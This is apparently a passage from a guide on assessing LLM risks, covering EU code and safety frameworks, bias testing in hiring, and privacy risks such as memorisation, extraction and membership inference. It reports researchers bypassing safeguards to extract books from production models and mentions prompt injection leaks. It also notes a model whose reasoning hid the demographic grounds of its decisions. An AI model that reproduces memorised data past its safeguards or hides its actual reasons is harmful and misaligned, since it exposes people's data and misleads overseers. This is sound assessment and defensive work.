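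Barrett and colleagues also want developers to track important risks that nobody can measure yet, and they assign each task to the organisation in the chain with substantially better information or ability than the others.

The drawback of this breadth is that "reasonably foreseeable" could cover thousands of uses of an LLM. The profile partly addresses this by naming a minimum set of steps, such as setting limits on acceptable risk and red-teaming, but a developer still has to decide how deeply to study each harm. The two documents work well together because a developer can use the profile to compile a long list of risks and the Code to assess the few that could justify stopping a release.

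### What companies do in practice

Many developers publish a safety framework, a document that describes how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent (Cohere) to 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without new research.

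Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and none reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Plans for handling loss of control mostly described open research. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company kept its word.

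These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less than that, so low scores are better evidence of vague public commitments than of careless testing. The scoring also involved judgement, and the criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on this study. The frameworks have changed since then. Google's April 2026 version, for example, added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, though not for manipulation.

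Reports on individual models show which risks companies assess. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers malicious use and loss of control, and tests abilities related to CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. Loss of control and the three tested areas are the Code's four specified risks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and the ability to speed up AI research, and includes exploratory work on models that act against their developers' intentions. Google handles other risks under separate policies.

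### The harms below the systemic level

Such an assessment can easily leave out ordinary discrimination and loss of privacy. Under the Code, developers are to consider both when they draw up the long list, and discriminatory bias counts as a possible source of systemic risk. But small and old models also have faults such as leaving foreign degrees out of summaries and repeating private phone numbers. Because these faults are not specific to the most advanced capabilities, they will often fail the test for the short list, however many people they affect.

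This limit makes sense because harms of this kind depend heavily on how a model is used, and data protection and discrimination law already apply to them. Thorough testing also takes time. Adding 20 ordinary harms, at 20 working days each, would take one team 400 working days and could delay tests for irreversible harms. The chapter's chairs wrote it for an expected 5 to 15 developers of the most advanced models, as one part of a larger body of law.

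The case against limiting the set of risks is that small harms add up. Suppose a bias in one model causes one in 1,000 loan applicants to be wrongly refused. If products built on the model handle 50 million applications a year, that is 50,000 wrong refusals, and each bank may see too few of them to notice. The banks also can't examine the training data, and the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet.

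A developer can more easily justify considering only a limited set of risks when deciding whether to stop a release than when deciding what to examine. Few people would withhold a model because it sometimes leaves a foreign degree out of a summary. But basic tests for bias and memorised personal data cost a small fraction of what a study with 10,000 people costs, and builders need the results.

### What builders need to be told

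The Code's Transparency chapter, which applies to a much wider group of models, covers what a developer passes on to builders. Signatories document each model, give builders the parts meant for them, and publish a contact for further requests. If a builder needs more information to understand the model's abilities and limits or to comply with the AI Act, the developer should normally provide it within 14 days, though it can protect trade secrets. Signatories update the documentation for new versions of the model and keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release.

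Public model cards often say much less than a builder needs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card recommends the model for coding, agents and business processes that last several weeks. It warns of hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) and occasional slowness, gives March 2026 as the date when the model's knowledge ends, and refers readers to an earlier model's card for more. A company building a loan summariser could not tell from this how often the model leaves something out. These invented entries show the difference that detail makes:

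| Subject | Too vague to use | Useful to a builder |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | "May make mistakes" | "In 2,000 summaries of loan files, 120 left out a qualification earned abroad" |
| Tested and untested uses | "Suitable for business" | "Tested on typed English and French. Not tested by voice or for credit decisions" |
| Data sources | "Public and licensed data" | "Web pages up to March 2026 and newspaper archives, 80 per cent in English. No customer conversations" |
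| Version changes | "Improved performance" | "Answers more medical questions than the last version, so repeat any medical tests" |

The developer should document which uses it has not tested, because a builder may otherwise assume they are approved. It should also state what would invalidate its assessment. The Code requires it to tell the AI Office the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. Builders need the same information, since they are often the ones who fine-tune the model or connect it to new tools.

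Version changes need the most attention because they happen so often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists at least seven cards published or updated between 26 August and 5 November 2026. A builder can keep up only if the developer announces each change in advance, says which behaviour it affects, and keeps the old version running long enough for the builder to repeat its tests.

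## Finding bias that comes from training data

Bias is a systematic difference in how a model treats or depicts groups of people. For example, a model that summarises loan applications is biased if it regularly leaves out degrees from foreign universities. Treatment includes decisions and advice, such as whom to interview or what salary to ask for. Depiction is what the model writes or draws, such as showing nearly every engineer as a man. One bad answer proves little because a model's answers vary, so an assessor needs many answers for each group. The assessor also has to look for differences in both directions, since some recent models favour groups that an older one put at a disadvantage.

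### How bias gets into a model

Some groups barely appear in the training data. A model trained on few texts about Kenyan universities may treat a degree from Nairobi as unimportant. Other groups appear often, but mostly in one kind of story, such as crime reports. The model learns these associations during pretraining, along with grammar.

Labels add the judgement of the people who made them. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on old CVs that its recruiters marked "interview" or "reject". If the recruiters undervalued women with career breaks, the model will learn to do the same, and a test against the same recruiters' other decisions will count this as accuracy. Training on people's ratings of answers can also add a bias, or reverse one, depending on what the raters prefer. (An attacker may even plant biased examples on purpose, which is a security problem.)

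### Counting what is in the data

A developer can begin by estimating what share of the training text comes from each source, language and region. The developer can then search the text for names and words that refer to groups and check which other words appear near them.

The amount of text makes bias in training data hard to find. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains roughly 11 trillion words, which would take one person about 85,000 years to read at 250 words a minute. Random samples help measure the larger shares. If a language makes up 1 per cent of documents, a sample of 10,000 will usually measure that share to within 0.2 percentage points. But very rare groups will usually be missing from such a sample. Texts also seldom state who wrote them. Outsiders usually can't examine the data at all, because developers rarely disclose it. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework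 for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) points out that outsiders have to prompt the model instead and look for bias across many outputs.

Image data can be easier to audit because some large sets are public. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examined about 400 million captioned web images. Software located the people, and three vision models labelled the perceived gender and ethnicity of a sample. The researchers trained classifiers on the cases where the models agreed, then applied them to nearly 200 million people in the images. The classifiers labelled about 42 per cent as men and 35 per cent as women. They labelled about 28 per cent as White, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people, and found no clear sign of ethnicity for more than half.

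The researchers then selected images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words. Men's share was 57 per cent higher in these images than in the whole set. The share of people perceived as Black was 51 per cent higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high. These figures depend on rough labels. In a check of 648 images, two human annotators often disagreed with each other on ethnicity, and the classifiers agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. The labels also describe how people look, which may differ from how they identify themselves.

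Such counts can show where a model is likely to be biased. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor", Girrbach and colleagues compared the share of women in the matching training images with the gender bias of models trained on this or similar data. A linear fit explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation in bias, both for CLIP, which matches images to text, and for the image generator Stable Diffusion. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not retrain the models on altered data. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive. The models still need testing, because the counts leave 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in gender bias unexplained.

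### Changing only the name, the dialect or the face

In a paired-prompt test, the assessor gives a model the same case twice and changes one detail that signals a group.

1. Choose a decision the model might influence, such as whom to call for an interview.
2. Write many cases and use many names for each group, so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual name.
3. Change only the signal, and keep the qualifications and wording the same.
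4. Run some prompts twice without any change, to see how much the answers vary anyway.
5. Count the pairs with different answers, separately for each direction.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used such a test on 14 models. They wrote pairs of candidate profiles for about 6,000 real American job advertisements, with distinctively White or Black names, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-named candidate in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is therefore

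(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

in favour of White names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four had no clear gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women, but GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap on race or gender.

Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected the bias from pretraining and then came closer to neutral. This explanation fits the results, but they did not test it and included only one model from 2023. There is stronger support for the practical lesson that an assessor can't assume a result for one version of a model holds for the next, or even that the bias still favours the same group.

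The bias a test finds also depends on what the model is asked to do. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (*Before a Human Reads the Name*, 2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. Average estimates were 1.0 to 2.8 per cent higher for men than for women with every model, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. A model that favours women for interviews could therefore still suggest lower pay for them.

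Part of this gap came from wording, because the men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When the researchers gave both versions the same description, the man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models prompted to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four prompted to act as the senior expert. A test of names alone would also miss bias triggered by dialect. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which models suggested less prestigious jobs in response to African American English.

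For models that accept images, the pair can be two versions of one photograph. In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited the faces in 48 photographs of people in six occupations to produce ten combinations of race and gender, keeping the clothes, pose and background the same. They tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When forced to choose between two people, the models tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person the user would feel more comfortable approaching. When given a face and a short biography, the models recommended different salaries for different faces, and the size and direction of the gap varied by model and occupation.

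The study used only 48 original photographs, so it can show that faces affect the answers but not how large the effect would be in ordinary use. Editing a face may also change its apparent age or expression. The researchers discarded 19 per cent of the two-person comparisons, mostly because the models refused to choose. Refusing is often the right response to such a question, so an assessor should report refusals as well as choices.

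### A good test result and a biased decision

A model can pass a simple bias test but show bias when the prompt is more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to screen CVs and told them to ignore race and gender. In a simple test, four open models had gaps of about 2 percentage points or less between the interview rates of Black and White candidates. When the prompt kept the same instructions against bias but also named a company, Meta, and included its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11, in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in this setting.

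Asking these three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet in that test. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the problem. These tests were simulations without detailed job descriptions or real applicants, but they were much closer to a hiring product than the simple test was.

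A model can show little bias on one test and much more on another. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, told models to answer exam questions as people with different identities, such as a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee, and found significant differences in only 5 of 720 comparisons. When users with such identities asked what salary to request, 111 of 400 comparisons differed significantly, and women often received lower figures than men. A developer that published only the exam results would not have warned builders about the salary advice. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) found that even widely used methods designed to measure bias rank the same models differently.

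### Comparing outcomes in a hiring product

Once a builder has made a product, it can compare outcomes by group. Suppose a screening tool processes two separate sets of 1,000 comparable CVs. It shortlists 22 per cent of group A and 16 per cent of group B. The ratio of the two rates is

16 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.73

and the gap is 6 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval for the gap is

0.06 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 1,000 + 0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 1,000)

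or about 2.6 to 9.4 points.

American employers often compare the ratio with the four-fifths rule, under which enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). A ratio of 0.73 is below that threshold. The interval for the gap also excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

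It is less clear whether the tool fails the rule, because the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.61 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be above 0.8. With 100 CVs in each set, the same percentages would give the same ratio, but the interval for the gap would run from about −5 to 17 points, which is consistent with no gap. The ratio also depends on how selective the tool is. Selection rates of 4 and 3 per cent fail the rule with a gap of 1 point, while rates of 90 and 74 per cent pass it with a gap of 16 points.

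The calculation also doesn't identify the cause. The CVs may differ in some way that nobody recorded, or the builder's instructions may reward something more common in group A. To narrow this down, the builder can run the same CVs through the model without the product's instructions and filters. If the gap remains, the developer can compare versions from before and after fine-tuning and look for a related pattern in the training data. The builder could also use paired CVs. If only the group A CV was shortlisted in 80 of 1,000 pairs, and only the group B CV in 20, the gap would again be 6 points, but the interval would narrow to about 4.1 to 7.9, and differences between the CVs could no longer explain the gap.

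The rule's legal status is uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the federal guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The National Law Review reported that the agency that enforces the guidelines in private employment planned to withdraw them, with final action projected for November. *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Constangy, argues that employers will remain liable for neutral practices that disproportionately affect a protected group. The ratio is still a useful warning sign, but meeting it never proved that a tool was fair or lawful.

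### When fairness measures conflict

The hiring example assumed comparable CVs. Real groups of applicants may differ in how many people suit the job, and then common measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, and the tool shortlists 80 per cent of suitable applicants and 10 per cent of unsuitable ones, whatever their group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 300 | 200 |
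| Suitable and shortlisted | 240 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and shortlisted | 70 | 80 |
| Share of applicants shortlisted | 31% | 24% |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 77% | 67% |

A suitable applicant has the same chance of being shortlisted in both groups, which is one reasonable meaning of fairness. But the ratio of shortlisting rates is 0.77, so the tool fails the four-fifths rule. The shortlist is also less reliable for group B. To shortlist 31 per cent of group B, the tool would have to add 70 people. Only 40 suitable applicants remain in that group, so at least 30 of the 70 would be unsuitable, and the two groups would no longer have equal error rates.

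A better model would reduce the conflict but rarely remove it. If b is the share of applicants who are suitable, t the share of suitable applicants shortlisted and f the share of unsuitable applicants shortlisted, then

share of the shortlist that is suitable = bt ÷ (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a tool shortlists the same share of suitable applicants from two groups, and the same share of unsuitable ones, but one group has a higher proportion of suitable applicants. The share of shortlisted applicants who are suitable will then differ between the groups, unless the tool never shortlists an unsuitable applicant. The builder therefore has to choose which measure matters most, and should give its reasons before it sees the results. For a first screening, it is sensible to give suitable applicants in both groups the same chance of being shortlisted, provided the employer can judge suitability without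 repeating old prejudices. Whichever measure the builder chooses, a gap between matched CVs is not justified, because their qualifications are the same.

### Remedies and what they cost

A developer can add material about missing groups, give it more weight in training, or add copies of sentences with the genders swapped. Girrbach and colleagues found a link between training images and gender bias, which suggests that such changes could reduce bias. Simply collecting more data may not, since they cite audits in which a larger set of 2 billion images led to more bias. Changes to pretraining data are also expensive to test because the developer has to train the model again.

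Changing a finished model is cheaper, but it can affect groups that the developer did not intend to help or harm. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four techniques to ten small open models, each time targeting bias about race, gender, religion or profession. They then measured all four. Their score combines how often a model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one (C, in per cent) with how often it prefers a stereotype to its opposite (S, ideally 50 per cent):

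score = C × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

A model with C = 90 and S = 60 scores 72. If a remedy removes the preference for stereotypes but lowers C to 70, the score falls to 70 even though the model is less biased.

The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6 per cent of 160 experiments. In 31.5 per cent of the checks on the other three kinds of bias, the score became significantly worse. Editing the weights reduced the preference for stereotypes most often, in 72.5 per cent of attempts, though its effects varied widely. The models tested had at most 7 billion weights and the benchmark has known flaws, so the percentages may not apply to leading models. The results are still a good reason to repeat the tests for every group after trying to reduce bias against one.

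Karvonen and Marks had better results by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. For race, they averaged the activations for prompts about Black people and for prompts about White people, and used the difference to find a direction u. They then moved each activation v to the midpoint b between the two groups along that direction:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender. In their realistic hiring tests, the remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the activations, so a builder that rents a closed model can't use it. The researchers tested it only for bias between Black and White candidates and between men and women.

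Builders can more easily change the product, but the simplest changes are often weak. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included a company description. Removing names from CVs doesn't remove every signal of race, since the open models favoured candidates who listed a historically Black college over those who listed a mostly White one. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) reports that output filters help only a little and that bias increased over successive turns of a conversation. Chat products therefore need to be tested on whole conversations.

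A builder could equalise shortlisting rates by setting a lower cut-off score for one group, but the tool would then treat equally qualified applicants differently, and the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids different cut-offs by race or sex in employment tests. It is safer to have the tool extract qualifications and work history and let a recruiter who can see the full CV make the decision. This takes staff time, and the builder still has to check whether the tool leaves out some groups' qualifications more often than others'.

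## Finding privacy risks

The CVs in a hiring product contain phone numbers, home addresses and dates of birth as well as qualifications. A company that trains a model on such files, or connects a model to them, has to check whether these details can reach people who should not see them. There are four main risks:

| Risk | Example | Who can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The model repeats personal data from its training set | It completes a sentence with a stranger's phone number | The developer, which can search the training data for a match; the builder, for data it used in fine-tuning |
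| Someone learns that a person's data was in the training set | An insurer works out that a clinic fine-tuned a model on an applicant's file | Whoever trained or fine-tuned the model, because they know which files they used |
| The model infers private facts | It works out a home address from a photograph of a garden | The developer, which can measure the ability; the builder, which knows what its users submit |
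| The product leaks prompts or connected files | A loan summary includes another applicant's payslip | The builder, which controls the accounts, files and logs |

### Why models memorise

A model has memorised a passage if it gives those words an unusually high probability because they were in its training data. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting someone's phone number just as it does for predicting any other text.

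Models are more likely to memorise information that is repeated in their training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted up to 256 copies of each of a set of biographies in the training data of several models. When 100 billion tokens of training data included 16 copies of a biography, a model with 8 billion weights almost always revealed a missing detail to an attacker who already knew most of the others. Attackers who knew only the person's name did much worse. The same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens, and a smaller model given the biographies only in the first quarter of its training had forgotten them by the end.

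Larger models also memorise more. Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, tested whether open models could complete real phone numbers, email addresses and Twitter handles from web pages. Among the three models that were trained on the same public collection of text, the one with 1.3 billion weights completed 138 of 3,000 phone numbers, the one with 2.7 billion completed 256, and the one with 6 billion completed 495, or about one in six.

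### Planting a secret

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to measure memorisation. The developer plants random secrets, known as canaries, in the training data, then checks whether the trained model assigns them a higher probability than random secrets that were left out.

1. Choose a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits.
2. Pick some numbers at random and add them to the training data, some once and others 10 or 100 times.
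3. Train the model as usual.
4. Rank each planted number among all the possible numbers by the probability the model gives it. (A sample of the alternatives can be enough for an estimate.)

The result is the canary's exposure, measured in bits:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are 1 billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of 1 billion is about 29.9.

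| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.9 bits | The model prefers it to every other number |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | Only 999 numbers score higher |
| 500 million | 1 bit | Typical of a number the model never saw |

A number that the model never saw can still reach a few bits by chance. The probability of reaching x bits is about 1 in 2ˣ, so about one in 32 such numbers will reach 5 bits, but only one in a million will reach 20. A developer should therefore plant many canaries and compare them with random numbers that it left out of the training data.

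In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news with the number 281265017 planted in it. The model gave that number the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. They also tested Smart Compose, a Google tool that suggests text for emails and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Even a canary (a planted sequence) with 10,000 copies reached an exposure of only 10 bits, and very rare canaries showed no sign of memorisation.

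These models were much smaller than today's LLMs, but researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned models. The measure can detect slight memorisation in them even if the model never outputs the secret. A builder can plant canaries in its own fine-tuning data in the same way.

Users may never come across a secret by accident, even if its exposure is high. In the experiment with 281265017, the model's most likely first digit was 0, so letting it continue the sentence would not have produced the number. An assessor also can't compare exposure between formats, because the maximum depends on the format and is only 13.3 bits for a four-digit PIN.

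### What researchers have extracted

Extraction means getting a model to produce text it has memorised. In a test by Nazare and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, completed 13 per cent of the phone numbers, 7 per cent of the email addresses and 6 per cent of the Twitter handles. As a share of attempts, phone numbers leaked most from five of the seven models tested. The paper describes handles as the easiest to extract, but it compares counts from lists of different lengths.

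Testing in English alone is not enough. With the surrounding text translated into French, Llama 3.2 3B still completed 111 phone numbers (388 in English) and 492 handles (548 in English). Rewording the text had a larger effect, typically cutting leaks of handles and email addresses to between a quarter and a third of their original level, even in English. The highest figures therefore apply to an attacker who has the original text and may be able to read the number on the same page. The harm is greater if the owner has since deleted that page.

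Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training data, but these do not always work. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract books from four of them. These are the shares of the first Harry Potter novel that they recovered nearly word for word in one run with each model:

| Model | Share of the book | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
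|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the table is not a ranking. Most attempts with the other books recovered 10 per cent or less. A famous novel is quoted and copied far more often than a private phone number, so these percentages are a poor guide to how much personal data similar attempts would recover. But the results for Claude show that a model may hold a text that it normally refuses to reproduce.

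A model may also complete a text correctly by guessing, for example when an email address combines a person's name with an employer's domain. To account for this, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) runs the same test on similar text that was not in the model's training data. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly produced the next 10 tokens for 7.5 per cent of Wikipedia passages from its training data, compared with an expected rate of 1.8 per cent for newer passages. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent. An assessor should ask for both rates, because the rate for training data alone can exaggerate the risk.

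A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract. If a passage has a probability p of appearing in one attempt, an attacker needs about 3/p attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 per cent would reliably appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. The 12.3 per cent figure is more relevant to a chat product. If the developer publishes the weights, the 68.5 per cent figure matters too, because anyone with a short list of candidate phone numbers can then compare the probabilities the model assigns to them.

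### Why membership tests often fail

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model on the records of its HIV patients. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person has HIV, even if the model never repeats any of the record. Membership tests estimate whether a text was in the training set, usually by checking whether the model predicts that text better than it predicts similar ones.

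Researchers often report the result as an AUC, which is the chance that a random text from the training set scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. On the largest model in *Hubble*, four common tests had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.57 for biographies that appeared once in the training data. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.90 for biographies that appeared 16 times and about 1 for those that appeared 64 times.

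Stronger tests do only moderately better. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 models of up to about 1 billion weights to compare models trained on a given text with models that were not. The AUC stayed below 0.7 when the attacked model was trained for one pass over its data, which is common for LLMs. Training a small model for two passes over half the data instead raised its AUC from 0.62 to 0.74. The results are probably weak because one text among millions barely changes the model, while texts already differ greatly in how predictable they are.

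Some of the better published results come from badly designed tests. Several studies reported AUCs of about 0.8 after taking texts from before a model's cut-off date as members and later texts as non-members. A test can do well on this comparison by recognising a text's date. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, note that methods with no access to the model can beat published membership tests on the same data. They instead take a version of the model saved partway through training and compare the texts used before that point with those used afterwards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) matches members and non-members by text quality, date and wording.

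An assessor should ask how the developer chose the comparison texts and how well a method that doesn't use the model does on them. If that method does as well as the membership test, the test's result is not evidence of a leak.

An AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that everyone's data is safe either. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC do not reflect the real risk. Suppose a test identifies 100 of the 10,000 patients in a model's training data with almost no false alarms and can only guess about the rest. Its AUC is about 0.505, yet it has exposed 100 people. The share of members a test finds at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 1 in 10,000, is more informative than its AUC. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well membership tests worked on it, so developers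 need to test for both. Membership tests are most useful for models fine-tuned on a small, sensitive dataset, especially after several passes over the data.

### Private facts from ordinary photographs and text

A model can work out facts about people who were never in its training data. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 models could work out where photographs had been taken. The models did poorly on generic street scenes but reached 61 per cent accuracy on images like those posted on social media. *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 located privacy-sensitive photographs far more accurately than non-experts did, an ability that a stalker with no special skill could use.

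Training text can also help a model connect a person to an account. In one of the *Hubble* tests, a model trained on chat logs was given a description of a person and had to pick their username from ten. It was right up to 34 per cent of the time when the logs appeared 64 times in its training data, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. When it was given the username and had to pick the description, it did little better than chance.

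To test for such inferences, a developer can collect photographs and messages from volunteers who have agreed to share the true answers. The developer should remove the location data that many cameras store in image files, or the test may measure how well the model reads that data. Comparing the model's answers with those of ordinary people shows how much more it can infer than a stranger could. The developer should also treat wrong answers as a privacy risk, since a false claim that an employee is pregnant can still keep her from being promoted.

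The builder has to decide which inferences its product needs. A travel app may have good reason to identify a landmark, but a dating app has little reason to tell users where a match took a selfie.

### Leaks from prompts and connected files

People type medical questions, client secrets and passwords into AI products, and companies connect these products to their email and documents. The products can leak this information even if the model hasn't memorised it. A product may mix up two users' conversations, keep prompts in a log that too many employees can read, or search files that the person asking has no right to open. An attacker can also cause a leak by hiding instructions in a document that the product reads (prompt injection).

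The builder can test for this with simpler planted secrets. In the loan summariser, it could put a different invented account number in each of 50 test applicants' files, then sign in as a loan officer who is allowed to see only one of the files. If any of the other 49 numbers appears in an answer, a search result or a log that the officer can open, the separation has failed. If the product accepts speech, the builder should repeat the test by voice, since Gemini-3-Pro disclosed or repeated credentials much more often in spoken cases than in typed ones.

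Instructions such as "never reveal other customers' data" are weak protection because the model may not follow them. Checking the officer's permissions before the product gives the model a file is safer, since the model can't repeat a file it never received.

### What data protection authorities ask for

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have a strong reason to argue that a model contains no personal data, even if they trained it on some. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this argument in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request.

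According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), authorities have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, the probability that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability that someone could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Authorities should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account their cost and the available technology. They may accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can use than for one open to the public. A model built to provide personal data from its training set, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

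This standard is very hard for a web-trained LLM to meet. Suppose a developer tries to extract personal data about 3,000 randomly chosen people and gets nothing. The rule of three puts the share of people at risk below 1 in 1,000, but if the training data covers 10 million people, up to 10,000 of them could still be at risk. The EDPB says that passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that a model resists those attacks. Given the extraction results from 2025 and 2026, an assessor should assume that such a model contains personal data unless the developer has strong evidence that it doesn't.

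The opinion also lists documents that authorities should ideally look for:

- any data protection impact assessment, or the reasons for not making one, and the advice of the company's data protection officer
- the measures taken to reduce the risk of identification, for each source of training data
- reports of who tested the model, when, how and with what results
- what the developer told deploying organisations about the remaining risks

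If an authority can't confirm from these that the developer made the model anonymous, it may find that the developer has failed in its duty to show compliance. An organisation that deploys someone else's model should also, if the model contains personal data, make an appropriate check that the developer did not process that data unlawfully, for instance by looking at the data's sources and at any rulings against the developer. Even if the model is anonymous, the GDPR covers the personal data that users type in.

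*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025), published in April 2025, gives more practical guidance. The EDPB commissioned the report from an outside expert, and it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's official position. According to the law firm MLGTS, the report's recommendations include audits, regularly updated risk registers and incident response plans. The report works through three examples: a customer service chatbot, a tool that monitors students' progress, and an assistant for travel and schedules. These may be more useful to developers than the opinion, which is addressed to authorities.

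Neither document settles the matter. The EDPB was planning guidelines on anonymisation and on collecting web data for generative AI, and an assessor should check for these and for national decisions. Courts may also rule on whether a model contains its training data. Ahmed and colleagues describe a German copyright ruling that text memorised in a model's weights can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

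### Remedies by cost and strength

| Remedy | Cost | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates from the training data | Low | Makes memorisation less likely | Single copies and reworded versions |
| Filtering out personal data before training | Moderate | Removes the details it recognises | Details it misses |
| Differential privacy | High | Puts a provable limit on the influence of each record | Facts repeated in many records; inference; leaks from connected files |
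| Output filters | Low | Block recognisable details, such as phone numbers | The data in the weights, and details in unusual forms |
| Short retention of prompts | Low | Limits what a later breach can expose | Memorised data and leaks during use |

Developers should remove duplicates first, because doing so takes few resources and repetition has a large effect. However, a *Hubble* model trained on differently worded versions of each biography could still supply the details. Filtering is harder to do well, and Nazare and colleagues note that it scales poorly to huge, uncurated collections of text.

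Differential privacy limits how much the trained model can depend on any one record. For any two training sets that differ by a single record, and any possible set of training outcomes, it guarantees that

P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

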